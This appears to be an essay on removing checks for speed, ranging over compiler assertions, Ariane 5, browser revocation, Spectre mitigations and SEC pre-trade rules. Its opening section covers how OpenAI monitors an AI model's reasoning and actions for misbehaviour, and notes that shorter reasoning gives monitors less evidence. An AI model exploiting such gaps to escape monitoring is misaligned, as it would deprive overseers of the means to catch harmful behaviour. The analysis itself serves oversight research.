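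GPT-6 Astra makes these options more relevant. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contains less evidence of misbehaviour than that of earlier models, partly because Astra needs fewer reasoning tokens to do the same work. Shorter reasoning saves compute and gives users their answers sooner. It also leaves the monitor less to read, so the overhead of monitoring can fall while the protection gets worse.

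OpenAI's monitors for Astra read its actions as well as its reasoning, and they still work well in most of the company's tests. If the reasoning becomes less informative in later models, OpenAI will have to compensate. It could escalate more cases, use stronger investigators or ask more follow-up questions, all of which would push the overhead above 20%. It could also accept the monitorability tax by deploying smaller models that reason for longer, but this would make both the product and the monitoring slower and more expensive.

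Better probes might avoid most of that expense, because they read activations and don't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI is looking into this. Its current system has probes in the first layer, but the later layers rely on what the agent did and wrote. A probe's score alone also gives an investigator little evidence for deciding whether to stop a training run.

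## Assertions and error handling left out of programs for speed

An automated investigator at OpenAI may have to read hours of an agent's activity before reaching a verdict. A check in ordinary software is often a single comparison of two numbers, which takes a modern processor less than a billionth of a second. But a program may make that comparison billions of times, and programmers have removed such checks for speed since at least the early 1970s.

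### How a compiler switch removes a check

An assertion is a statement in a program that tests a condition and reports an error or stops if the condition is false. The third line of this C++ fragment is an assertion:

```cpp
std::vector<int> prices = {10, 20, 30};
std::size_t i = 42;
assert(i < prices.size());
std::println("{}", prices[i]);
```

The list holds three prices, and the last line looks up the one at position 42. In a test version, the assertion fails and the program stops with a message that gives the file and line number. Developers commonly build the customer version with the switch `-DNDEBUG`, which makes the compiler skip every assertion in the program. The source code stays the same, so nobody has to decide which assertions are worth keeping.

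Without the assertion, the program continues to the last line and reads whatever is in memory past the end of the list. It may print a meaningless number or crash. If an attacker can choose the position, the same mistake may reveal a password. According to Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024), accesses outside the intended bounds accounted for 40% of the memory-safety exploits that attackers are known to have used over a decade.

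Many languages guard against this automatically with a bounds check, which compares each position with the length of the list before the program uses it. Defaults differ between languages and between kinds of check:

| Language | Assertions in the released program | Bounds checks in the released program |
|---|---|---|
| C++ | On, unless the developer sets `NDEBUG` | Off for ordinary access with square brackets |
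| Java | Off, unless someone starts the program with `-ea` | On |
| Rust | `assert!` on, `debug_assert!` off | On |

Rust also drops the check for integer overflow from its release builds, as Davis, Pai and Palit (2026) note in *Cross-Layer Characterization and AI-Assisted Diagnosis of C-to-Rust Performance*. Integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space the program has set aside for it.

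### Hoare's objection

In *Hints on Programming Language Design* (1973), the British computer scientist Tony Hoare called it absurd to check a program elaborately during debugging, when nobody trusts the results, and then remove the checks from production runs, where a wrong result could be expensive or disastrous. He compared this to a sailor wearing a lifejacket for lessons ashore and taking it off before setting sail.

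He also objected on more practical grounds that if developers use one compiler for debugging and another for production, a subtly incorrect program may behave differently under each, leaving the programmer with no help in finding the mistake. The same applies to a switch that removes assertions, because the program customers run is then not quite the one developers tested.

In the same paper, Hoare wrote that cheaper computers could justify a loss of efficiency of 10% or 20%, or even 30% or 40%, but not a factor of two. His case for keeping checks is therefore much stronger if they add little running time.

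In the early 1960s, Hoare designed a compiler for the computer manufacturer Elliott Brothers. Programs built with it checked every array position against both the upper and lower bounds each time they used it. In *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, his Turing Award lecture, Hoare (1980) recalled that the company later asked its customers whether they wanted an option to switch off the checks in production to make programs faster. They unanimously said no, because they knew how often array-bounds errors occurred there. Hoare noted "with fear and horror" that language designers and users still had not learned the lesson.

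In *Assertions* (2003), he described the performance penalty as significant, but these customers kept the checks anyway. Still, this is one man's recollection of one small manufacturer's customers. The customers had also used the checks for years and seen the errors they caught, whereas a developer who has never had the checks sees only the expected slowdown.

### When stopping does more harm than the error

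Stopping a program when a check fails can be worse than letting the error pass. For example, if an assertion fails in the part of a word processor that suggests synonyms, the program might close and lose an hour of unsaved writing. Without the assertion, the user might see a strange suggestion instead.

By 2003 Hoare was working at Microsoft, whose Office programs contained more than a quarter of a million assertions. Developers used them mainly in testing, where they could run huge numbers of tests overnight and see in the morning which assertions had failed. They often left the assertions out of the version they shipped, partly for speed and partly because an error report would confuse a customer in the middle of a job.

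Many teams kept their assertions, however, and wrote recovery code to run when one failed. Hoare thought that simply continuing in an unexpected, untested state would run a grave risk of a crash. His ideal was to omit only assertions that had been proved never to fail.

Recovery code takes time to write and test, and there must be a safe action for it to take. A word processor can save the document and restart, but a rocket's guidance computer has fewer safe options.

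### Ariane 5

The European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course, broke up and exploded on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too large for the space the software allotted to it.

The rocket carried two inertial reference systems to measure its orientation and motion. Each had its own computer, but both ran the same software, almost unchanged from the older Ariane 4. One sent data to the main flight computer, and the other was on standby in case the first failed.

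Part of this software aligned the unit's instruments before launch. It served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. Engineers had designed it this way for earlier Ariane rockets so that they could restart a countdown that stopped in its last few seconds without taking 45 minutes or more to redo the alignment. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the old and new rockets would have the same software.

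The alignment software calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. It then converted the value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always stayed well below that limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value became too large to convert.

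Engineers had found seven variables that could cause this kind of error, but they protected only four because the project had set a maximum workload of 80% for the computer. They reasoned that each of the other three, including the horizontal bias, either had a physical limit or had a large margin of safety.

The reasoning was wrong for the horizontal bias. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test it, and the project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. The source code contained no direct justification for the decision. The assumption was somewhere in a large volume of documents, where outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

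The computer did detect the error. The specification required it to respond to any such error by reporting a failure, recording what had happened and shutting down its processor. The standby unit shut down first. The active unit had the same error about 0.05 seconds later and also shut down, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The main computer received diagnostic data from the active unit, treated them as flight data, and swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned so sharply that the air tore off its boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

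The board wrote that the decision to stop the processor "finally proved fatal". The shutdown rule came from a habit of planning only for random hardware faults. If a component breaks in one unit, it makes sense to switch that unit off and use the other. But a design error is present in both units, and here the rule switched off two working computers. The board thought they could have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's orientation.

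The horizontal bias value that caused the failure had no use in flight, and if the software had stored a wrong value and carried on, the rocket would probably have flown normally. Ariane 5 therefore only partly supports Hoare's side of the argument. Engineers left out error handling to save processor time, and the unhandled error destroyed the rocket. But it did so because a check stopped a working system, and having no check on that conversion might have been safer.

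It is also unclear how much the 80% limit mattered. The limit forced the engineers to choose which variables to protect, but with the right trajectory data they could have protected the horizontal bias and stayed within the limit. The published report gives no figure for the workload that three more protections would have added. The computer was also running alignment software that served no purpose after lift-off. Switching that software off at lift-off would have freed some capacity and avoided the error.

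A realistic test would have found the problem on the ground. The project had planned to include the real units in its simulations of the whole flight, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because the test equipment could not produce signals as precise as those of the real units. The board accepted the technical arguments but thought it risky to assume that a unit was suitable for Ariane 5 because it had passed its own tests or had worked on Ariane 4.

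The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that engineers would switch off the alignment function after lift-off, test the unit's electronics with real trajectories, and stop the processor from shutting down when it detected a fault.

### What bounds checks cost now

Ariane's engineers had to work within the limits of a small computer. On current processors, a bounds check usually needs a comparison and a conditional jump, and the processor predicts the jump's outcome to avoid waiting. The prediction is almost always right because bounds checks in a working program almost always pass.

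Flater and Guthrie (2013) wrote in *A Case Study of Performance Degradation Attributable to Run-Time Bounds Checks* that programmers routinely leave out bounds checks because they assume the checks would slow their programs down. In a C++ loop that wrote to an array in order, the researchers found that a standard access method with bounds checking was 0.88% slower than the fastest method they tried. A short loop that moves through memory in order is about the easiest case, so this result alone is weak evidence about large programs.

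Much better evidence has since come from Google, which turned on bounds checks in the standard C++ library that its services use, including performance-critical parts of Search, Gmail and YouTube. The average performance impact across its services was 0.30%. Google had expected the checks to add too much overhead for production, according to *Safety at Scale* (Yasuda, 2025), slides by one of its engineers.

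Google measured performance before release and continued to monitor it as the checks spread to more services, but it does not specify whether the 0.30% refers to processor time, delay or something else. The figure is also an average for a system in which engineers had already dealt with some of the worst cases. A very small number of components did not use the checks, and a handful of critical code paths used unchecked access after careful review. The overhead would presumably have been higher if everything had been checked.

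Even 0.30% amounts to a lot of hardware at Google's scale. If the figure refers to processor time, it would equal the work of 3,000 servers for a company with a million. Google acknowledges that the change needed substantial computing resources.

The checks had less overhead than expected for several reasons. Compilers had become better at removing redundant checks, partly because newer languages check bounds by default and their developers had worked on removing the unnecessary ones. Google also used profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses records of real runs to favour the most common paths through a program. Removing one unnecessary check reduced the average performance impact from 0.35% to 0.30%.

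The checks uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some of which had been in the code for over a decade. Google expects them to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google staff played attackers. Yasuda's slides give a rough count of a thousand bugs each in tests, pre-production and production. The production bugs had survived the first two stages, which supports Hoare's argument for keeping checks in the released program.

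The Google engineers had also worried that checks could halt a working service. A program that reads slightly past the end of a list may seem to work for years, but with a bounds check it crashes every time it does so. Google therefore enabled the checks in tests first, then spent months extending them to production, fixing bugs as they appeared. Enabling them everywhere in one day might well have caused an outage. Segmentation faults (crashes caused by access to forbidden memory) fell by 30%.

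### Where checks are still expensive

How much a check slows a program depends heavily on where in the program it runs. Davis and colleagues compared 12 programs in C with Rust versions that check bounds. For eight of them, at least one Rust version was faster than the C program or less than 10% slower. But selection sort, a simple sorting algorithm, took 2.95 times as long in Rust.

Selection sort repeatedly searches the unsorted part of a list for its smallest item. Sorting the 200,000 numbers in the test takes about 20 billion comparisons, and the Rust program checked bounds inside the loop that makes these comparisons. The checks also prevented the compiler from rearranging the loop to run faster.

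Davis and colleagues added a compiler step that makes the program test, before the loop starts, whether all the positions the loop will use are within bounds. If so, the program runs a copy of the loop without the checks; otherwise it runs the original loop, which stops at the same error as before. Selection sort then took the same time as in C, with no loss of protection.

The same approach works for the programs that run AI models. In *Fearless Concurrency on the GPU* (2026), Elibol, Roesch and colleagues, most of them at the chip company Nvidia, studied matrix multiplication and attention on graphics chips. Simple bounds checks added 17–22% to the running time. The team's compiler removed the checks it could prove unnecessary and moved others to the start of a loop or to the ordinary processor that launches the work. The programs then ran about as fast as the versions without checks.

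Older C code is much harder to protect without a large slowdown. A C++ list stores its own length, but a C pointer is only an address, so a check must first find where the object at that address begins and ends. On SPEC CPU 2017, a standard set of demanding programs, *Byte-level Object Bounds Protection* (2026) reports an average overhead of 59.5% for its own method, PRISM, and 52.2% for an earlier one, ShadowBound. Both are well above the 40% that Hoare was willing to consider. Google's 0.30% does not cover this kind of access, and Google's code contains roughly ten million pointer declarations. Yasuda adds that run-time protection against another common error, using memory after the program has released it, still has several times the overhead of bounds checking.

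These results are partly consistent with the view of Bjarne Stroustrup, the creator of C++. He wrote in 2024 that checking every array position had been too slow where raw performance was needed and still was in many applications, although he also called range errors a significant problem. A developer may need to remove a check from a slow inner loop, but that is a weak reason to remove checks from the rest of the program, where Google's experience suggests that few users would notice them.

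In *Standard library hardening*, Varlamov and Dionne (2025) proposed adding the checks to the official C++ standard. They kept the list short so that most programs could run the checks without slowing down too much. In their experience, a few widely used checks do far more good than a long list that few people turn on. The 2026 edition of the standard includes the checks, as Herb Sutter notes in *Poll*. Developers will probably turn them on with a compiler switch, so a team that wants more speed can still leave them off.

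C++26 has a general setting for assertions called "observe", under which a program reports a failure and continues running. *Trip report* (Sutter, 2025) records that the C++ standards committee adopted a proposal to rule out this setting for the library's checks. A program that continued after a failed bounds check could then make the memory access the check had caught.

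## Browser and processor protections removed for speed

A bounds check uses only data already in the computer, but a web browser checking whether a site's certificate is still valid may have to contact another company's server and wait for a reply. In 2012 Google announced plans to drop this check from Chrome. Mozilla kept it in Firefox, and in 2025 found a faster way to do it.

### What the browser asks

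A certificate is a signed file that links a cryptographic key to a particular website. A company called a certificate authority issues it, and the browser uses it to tell a real bank from an impostor. Anyone who steals the bank's private key can pose as the bank until the certificate expires, which in 2014 could take up to five years. If the bank discovers the theft, the authority can revoke the certificate early, but a browser may keep accepting it until it receives notice of the revocation.

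A browser can check whether a certificate has been revoked by downloading the certificate authority's list of revoked certificates. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found some lists of up to 76 MB. The browser can instead use the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), in which it sends the authority the certificate's serial number and receives a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". It may need several answers for one site if it also checks the authority's own certificate, which could have been revoked too (APNIC, *Revocation of X.509 certificates*, 2026).

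The browser should verify the server's identity before it sends a password or even requests a page, so OCSP is usually a blocking check, and the page doesn't load until it finishes.

### Google's case for dropping the check

Adam Langley, who worked on Chrome, gave the reasons in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on his blog ImperialViolet. A successful OCSP check took about 300 milliseconds at the median but nearly a second on average, so some checks must have been very slow. If nine in ten took 300 milliseconds, for example, the tenth would have taken about seven seconds. The checks also revealed the user's IP address and the sites they were visiting to the certificate authority.

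Those drawbacks might have been acceptable if the check had stopped attacks, but browsers usually failed open, meaning that they loaded the page even when the check ended in a network error. They did this because some networks block the check. A hotel's Wi-Fi login page, for example, may have a certificate to check, but the network blocks every other site, including the certificate authority's server, until the guest logs in. A browser that required an answer could never show the login page.

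An attacker has to intercept the victim's traffic to use a stolen key, and somebody who can do that can usually block the OCSP request too. The browser then gets no answer and accepts the revoked certificate. Langley compared the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". He acknowledged that an attacker close to the website's server might be unable to block users' requests to the certificate authority, but he thought such an attacker could get new certificates from other authorities instead.

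Browsers could have failed closed instead. Liu, Tome and colleagues favoured this, partly because customers would then put pressure on authorities with unreliable servers. In their tests, Internet Explorer 11 already rejected a site's certificate when it could not get an answer. But if browsers fail closed, an attacker who knocks an authority's server offline could block every site that uses its certificates. Let's Encrypt was handling about 340 billion OCSP requests a month at the start of 2025, according to APNIC, so an outage there would have affected many people.

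The argument from speed soon weakened. Zhu, Amann and Heidemann, in *Measuring the Latency and Pervasiveness of TLS Certificate Revocation*, recorded about 41 million OCSP lookups at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2015. The median lookup time had fallen to about 20 milliseconds, mainly because certificate authorities had moved their answers to content delivery networks, which keep copies on servers close to users. If the browser ran the check while it set up the connection, the user would almost never notice a delay. However, a large university has a better connection than most homes, and a small share of lookups, fewer than one in 1,000, still took between five seconds and eight minutes. Faster servers also didn't address the better reason for removing the check, which was that it failed open.

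### A replacement with most revocations missing

Google replaced the online check with a short list of revoked certificates, called a CRLSet, which it sends to Chrome through the browser's update system. For a certificate on the list, this protects users better than OCSP, because an attacker would have to block updates continuously from the day of revocation instead of only during the attack.

The list included only a small fraction of revoked certificates. In April 2014 it had about 24,000 entries from 53 authorities, out of more than two million revoked certificates, according to the software company GRC's *Security Certificate Revocation Awareness*. Liu, Tome and colleagues later found that only 0.35% of 11.5 million revocations had ever appeared on it. Coverage was better for the 1,000 most popular sites, but still only about 10%.

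The Heartbleed bug let attackers steal private keys from web servers, usually without leaving evidence in the server's logs. Mutton (2014), in *Certificate revocation*, reported that website owners revoked more than 80,000 certificates in the week after the bug became public in April 2014. Some belonged to customers of Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites. Netcraft's *Chrome users oblivious to Heartbleed revocation tsunami* noted that these certificates were not yet on Google's list, so Chrome would give no warning if someone used one to impersonate a site.

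Langley replied in *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014) that Google had never meant the list to be complete. The company had hoped that authorities would separate urgent revocations from administrative ones, such as a site changing its certificate early, but most had not. From a quick search that found 4.2 million revocations, he estimated that a complete list would take up 39 MB. He expected the number to double about three times in five years, to 35 million revocations and 300 MB, and doubted that such a list was the best use of a phone's storage and bandwidth.

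Langley's forecast was much too high. Ten years later, *Clubcards for the WebPKI* (Schanck, 2025) counted a little over 8 million revoked certificates. At the same nine bytes or so per entry, a complete list would have been about 75 MB. That was still too much to send to every phone, but a compressed version was more realistic than his numbers suggested.

Both sides of this dispute were largely right. The online check gave little protection against an attacker on the network, so Chrome's users lost little when Google removed it. But the new list protected them against only a small share of stolen certificates. Chrome became faster immediately, which may have made a complete replacement seem less urgent.

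### Firefox's complete list

In 2017, researchers proposed CRLite, a way to compress the full list. It relies on public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. Mozilla can use the logs to work out in advance whether each known certificate has been revoked, then pack the results into a small file.

Schanck, an engineer at Mozilla, designed the version that Firefox now uses. In November 2024 there were about 900 million valid certificates and 8 million revoked ones. Storing one bit for each would take about 114 MB. CRLite needs far less because it uses two filters:

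1. Every revoked certificate passes the first filter. A valid certificate passes only by chance, one time in 2^k, where k is a number the designer chooses. With k = 6 that is one in 64, so about 14 million valid certificates pass along with the 8 million revoked ones.
2. The second filter stores roughly one bit for each of these 22 million certificates, which separates the revoked ones from the valid ones.

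With r revoked certificates and v valid ones, the size is approximately

r × k + r + v ÷ 2^k bits

which gives 48 + 8 + 14 = 70 million bits, or just under 9 MB. Schanck reduced this to 6.7 MB by encoding each authority's certificates separately, since some authorities revoke a much larger share than others. That is less than seven bits per revoked certificate.

An earlier version worked, but by mid-2024 it would have required each user to download about 26 MB every ten days, which is one reason Mozilla had never turned it on for everyone. The new version needs an average of 300 kB a day, about a ninth as much.

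Mozilla turned it on for all desktop users in Firefox 137, which Feisty Duck's *Mozilla fixes certificate revocation checking* listed for release on 1 April 2025. Mozilla's *CRLite* reports that OCSP requests had been blocking connections for 100 milliseconds at the median. As CRLite's share of revocation checks rose from zero to 80%, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds. (The median connection took less time than the median OCSP request, presumably because browsers store recent answers and most connections need no new request.)

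The local check is also more private, because the browser no longer has to tell anyone which site the user is visiting, and an attacker can't make it fail by blocking a request during an attack. In Firefox's test version, the file had information about 93% of the certificates that users encountered. Mozilla says Chrome's list takes twice as much data to download each day but includes only about 1% of all revocations. It also argues that a browser can't safely pick out the important revocations, because certificate authorities give no reason for about half of them.

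For most of the 13 years between Langley's post and Firefox 137, Firefox users waited for a revocation check that an attacker could disable, while Chrome users had a fast check that missed most revoked certificates. None of the mobile browsers that Liu, Tome and colleagues tested checked for revocation at all.

Linux software outside browsers still doesn't check revocation when it makes secure connections, according to Ochtman in *Upki*. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, is paying for a tool based on Mozilla's work. Its June 2026 test version lets developers set a policy for missing revocation data, according to *upki preview for Ubuntu* (2026), so they still have to decide whether to fail open or closed.

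### Spectre protections in graphics software

Processors save time by guessing which instructions come next and running them early, then discarding the results if the guess was wrong. Spectre attacks, which became public in 2018, steer the guesses so that the discarded work uses secret data and leaves traces an attacker can use to work out the secret.

The defences, called mitigations, restrict this guessing in risky situations. They slow down ordinary work as classifiers do, so operators have a similar reason to remove them, although mitigations don't label anything safe or unsafe.

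In 2025 Canonical and Intel agreed to leave the security mitigations out of Ubuntu's version of Intel's Compute Runtime, which lets programs use a graphics chip for general calculations. Goodin (2025) reported in *Ubuntu disables Intel GPU security mitigations, promises 20% performance boost* that users could expect up to 20% more speed, which would cut a one-hour job to as little as 50 minutes. Games would probably not run faster, because they don't normally use this software.

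The security teams at Canonical and Intel concluded that the Spectre mitigations in the graphics software no longer offered "enough security impact to justify the current performance tradeoff", because the kernel, the core of the operating system, already had its own. The kernel mitigations stayed on. Users with a modified kernel that lacked them would see a warning, and Canonical advised them to build the graphics software themselves with the mitigations included. The ready-made versions that Intel published already left the mitigations out, according to a Phoronix report quoted in Slashdot's *Ubuntu To Disable Intel Graphics Security Mitigations To Boost GPU Performance*.

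Most of the researchers Goodin consulted agreed with the decision. They knew of no Spectre attacks outside research, and one, Graham Sutherland, argued that such attacks take a lot of engineering and rarely produce anything useful. Another advised against turning off this kind of protection on servers that several customers share. In *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections* (Schneier on Security, 2025), the security expert Bruce Schneier also supported the change because there are much easier ways to attack a computer.

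Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, objected that this assumes researchers know about every attack of this kind. Researchers have kept finding new variants since 2018, and nobody knows how hard the next one will be to use. Another reader quoted the Ubuntu developer's doubts, including the possibility that the mitigations had been hiding another bug.

Robinson has a point about the lack of known Spectre attacks. Attackers have had little reason to develop them while most computers had mitigations, so their absence doesn't show that the mitigations were unnecessary. The kernel's protection is a much better argument for removing the second layer. With the kernel's protection in place, removing that layer exposes users only to attacks that the kernel doesn't stop, and Canonical can restore it by changing one build setting.

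### A Windows protection that gamers can turn off

Memory integrity, a feature of Windows 11, helps stop attackers from inserting their own code into the system. It also helps ensure that drivers, the programs that control hardware, are signed and trustworthy. Microsoft says on its support site that the feature can slow down some gaming computers. Gamers who want more speed can turn off memory integrity and another feature, Virtual Machine Platform, while they play and turn both back on afterward. Microsoft warns that the device may be vulnerable while the features are off.

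The advice to disable certain Windows 11 security features for faster gaming dates from October 2022, when WinBuzzer's *Windows 11 Gaming Can Be Improved by Disabling Certain Security Features* (2022) covered it. HotHardware's *Gamers, Here's How To Optimize Gaming Performance On Windows 11* tested it with the game *Shadow of the Tomb Raider* and gained an average of 5 frames per second. That would be an improvement of about 8% for a computer that previously ran the game at 60 frames per second, and about 3% for one that ran it at 150.

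Following the advice properly is inconvenient because each change may require a restart. Many gamers will probably leave the protection off, much as many Claude Code users wrote broad rules to avoid permission prompts. They would then do their banking on a less protected computer for the sake of a slightly higher frame rate in games.

### Four questions before removing a check

These cases suggest four questions for anyone who wants to remove a check to save time.

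| Case | Did the check work? | Was it duplicated elsewhere? | What replaced it? | Who bore the risk meanwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's online revocation checks | Rarely against an attacker on the network | No | A list with about 1% of revocations or fewer | Chrome users, mostly without knowing |
| Firefox's online revocation checks | Rarely against an attacker on the network | No | A nearly complete local list | Few people, because the replacement came first |
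| Ubuntu's graphics mitigations | Probably, but there were no known attacks to stop | Yes, largely, in the kernel | Nothing new | Mainly users with modified kernels, who get a warning |
| Windows memory integrity | Probably | Not fully | Nothing | The gamer who turned it off |

A check that an attacker can easily switch off is a good candidate for removal because it delays everyone and protects hardly anyone, but the threat it was meant to stop still exists. Google had a good answer to the first question but a poor one to the third.

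Removing a check because another one duplicates it is justified only if the duplicate still works when the removed check would have been needed. Ubuntu's kernel mitigations probably meet this condition for known attacks. Ariane 5's standby computer did not meet it, because it ran the same software as the active computer and failed in the same way.

Of the four, Mozilla made its changes in the safest order. It ran CRLite alongside OCSP, measured both, and did not plan to switch off OCSP for the most basic type of certificate until Firefox 142, five versions after CRLite launched. This took longer, and Firefox users had slower connections in the meantime.

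It is easy to overlook who takes the risk when a protection is removed for speed, because it may not be the people who gain the speed. A gamer who turns off memory integrity gets both the speed and the risk, and has at least read a warning. Chrome's users also got faster pages, but few could have known that their browser would accept most revoked certificates. The owner of a website with a stolen key gained nothing from the faster browser, and revoking the certificate did little to protect visitors who used Chrome. When a company removes a check because its rivals have done so, it has even less reason to consider people like that owner.

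## Stock trading without pre-trade checks, and the rule that ended it

By 2009, some US stockbrokers were letting their fastest customers place orders that the brokers had not checked, and brokers that kept their checks risked losing those customers. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, ended the practice with a rule it adopted in November 2010.

### Naked access

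Only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange, so an investment fund needs a broker to trade there. Normally the broker receives each order, checks it and passes it on. The SEC (2010) describes a faster arrangement called sponsored access, in which the customer's orders go straight to the exchange under the broker's identifier. Traders call the arrangement naked access if the orders aren't checked before they reach the exchange.

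The broker is legally responsible for every trade under its identifier, even if it doesn't know what the customer is doing. Mary Schapiro, then the SEC's chairman, compared letting customers trade without pre-trade checks to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license".

A pre-trade check is a blocking check that compares each order with limits the broker has set in advance. It typically asks:

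- whether the price is close to the current market price, which would stop someone who meant to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but typed 2 shares at $2,000
- whether the order is unusually large, or looks like an accidental repeat of an earlier one
- whether it would take the customer over a credit limit, counting orders that are still waiting to trade
- whether the customer is allowed to trade that stock at that moment.

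Most of these tests compare two numbers, much like a bounds check. The credit test is harder because it needs a running total across all the exchanges a customer uses. The SEC lets a broker avoid this by dividing the credit limit among the exchanges. For example, a customer with $1 million of credit and access to five exchanges might get $200,000 at each. Each exchange's check then needs only local figures, which should make it faster. But dividing the limit also causes more false refusals, because a customer who has used up $200,000 at one exchange can't place another order there, even with $800,000 unused elsewhere.

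### Why microseconds mattered

A delay of 50 milliseconds hardly matters to a chatbot user, but it can lose a high-frequency trader a trade that other programs are also trying to make. If news makes a stock worth $20.05 while another firm is still offering shares at $20.01, the first buyer to reach the exchange gains 4 cents a share and the second gets nothing. The seller is also racing to cancel its offer.

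The Chicago Fed's *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010) explains that traders measured these delays in microseconds (millionths of a second). Every 100 miles between a trader's computer and the exchange's added about a millisecond, so many firms rented space next to the exchange's machines. At that rate, a check that took 100 microseconds would add as much delay as moving the trader's computer 10 miles farther from the exchange.

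The research firm Aite Group estimated that naked access made up 38% of daily US stock trading volume, according to press reports cited by the SEC. This is probably at the high end. Lime Brokerage, a broker that supported action on naked access, told the SEC that estimates ranged from 10% to 38%, although it thought naked access made up a much larger share of orders placed.

### Two minutes without a check

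The SEC worked out what a faulty program could do. Trading programs could already place more than 1,000 orders a second, so if one malfunctioned and nobody noticed for two minutes,

1,000 orders per second × 120 seconds = 120,000 orders

120,000 orders × 300 shares × $20 = $720 million

This figure is the value of the orders, not the loss. The firm would lose $36 million if all of them went through and the price then moved 5% against it.

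Two minutes may be optimistic. The Chicago Fed describes a US trading firm that became insolvent in 16 seconds in 2003, after an employee who had nothing to do with its algorithms switched one on. The firm took 47 minutes to realise it was insolvent. In September 2008, mistaken orders from one market participant briefly cut the price of Google's shares by as much as 93%.

At least one firm, the futures broker MF Global, had removed trade limits to make trading faster. In February 2008, it lost $141.5 million when a rogue trader placed orders outside normal hours. Its risk systems had other failures too, so the missing limits may not account for the whole loss.

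### Why a careful broker might give in

Losses like these gave brokers a good reason to keep their checks, and the SEC knew of some that refused to offer naked access because of the risk. The SEC warned that without a rule, "competitive and economic pressures" could force them to offer it anyway.

An example with invented numbers shows how. Two brokers compete for fast traders who together pay $20 million a year in fees. If both brokers check orders, or neither does, they split the fees equally. If only one offers naked access, it gets $16 million and the other gets $4 million. A broker that offers naked access loses an average of $3 million a year to trading errors. The table shows what each broker earns after those losses.

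| | Broker B checks orders | Broker B offers naked access |
|---|---|---|
| **Broker A checks orders** | A: $10 million, B: $10 million | A: $4 million, B: $13 million |
| **Broker A offers naked access** | A: $13 million, B: $4 million | A: $7 million, B: $7 million |

A earns $3 million more by offering naked access, whether or not B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore offer it and earn $7 million each, instead of the $10 million each they would have earned if both had kept their checks. Neither can fix this alone, because a broker that brings back its checks while the other does not drops from $7 million to $4 million.

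Dropping the checks brings a broker $6 million in extra fees in either column of the table, so it will drop them as long as it expects errors to cost it less than that. The broker counts only its own losses, so the table leaves out those of an investor who sells at a wildly wrong price because of somebody else's faulty program.

A penalty averaging more than $3 million a year for offering naked access would lead both brokers to run the checks instead, and both would be better off. This may be why some brokers wanted a rule. Wedbush Securities told the SEC that certain checks should apply to all orders, "thereby eliminating the performance or speed differential".

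In practice, some brokers kept their pre-trade checks. But Craig (2016), in *Checking the Unchecked*, recalls that fast traders favoured the few large brokers that offered naked access, and that smaller brokers could compete for this business after the SEC banned naked access. Craig worked for Fidessa, which sold trading software to those smaller brokers, so he had an interest in telling the story this way.

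### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

Under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, a broker must run automated checks before an order reaches an exchange or similar trading system. The checks must be designed to reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, look like mistakes, or break rules that apply before trading. The rule covers the broker's own trading as well as its customers'. The SEC estimated that it would apply to about 1,375 brokers.

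The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. It can buy them from an outside supplier, but not from the customer whose orders they check, because the customer would then be checking itself. Customers may add stricter limits. A broker can assign some regulatory checks to another registered broker that knows the customer better, but the first broker remains responsible for them.

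At least once a year the broker must review how well its checks work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The SEC also tried to avoid redundant checks. When an exchange uses a broker to forward an order to another exchange with a better price, the order has already passed a full set of checks, so the broker can skip most of them. The broker still has to screen for mistakes, because forwarding could introduce new ones.

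### Objections and the SEC's reply

The SEC received 47 comment letters. Nearly all supported its general aim, but many objected to the details.

According to one letter, some small trading firms depended so heavily on speed that sending their orders through a broker's checks would make their algorithms useless. Another letter writer warned that requiring checks independent of the customer "could destroy the business model" for certain arrangements. Others expected small brokers to go out of business and liquidity to fall, making it harder for investors to trade without moving the price.

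One letter proposed an asynchronous check that would let orders through and stop a customer only after completed trades had exceeded the limit. The SEC rejected this because losses can build up too quickly in electronic markets. However, the SEC did allow brokers to count a waiting order at less than its full value if they estimated from their models that it was unlikely to trade, which reduces false refusals for traders who cancel most of their orders.

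Brokers also disputed the cost. The SEC estimated that the checks would cost the whole industry about $114 million to set up and $113 million a year to run. Each figure works out to a little over $80,000 per broker. Some firms expected to pay more than $1 million or $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figures were averages and that most brokers already had nearly everything they needed. Its totals cover systems and staff but leave out any trades firms would lose through delay.

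The SEC acknowledged that the rule would probably increase latency, reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, and that it might hurt small brokers. It judged that preventing unchecked trading justified these effects.

### Faster checks

Brokers could reduce the delay by moving checks onto field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular job. Markets Media's *Why the SEC's Market Access Rule is the Critical Test for Compliance* (2012) reports that these chips could run the required checks in nanoseconds (billionths of a second), adding almost no latency. That is the industry's description of its products, and the article gives no measurements.

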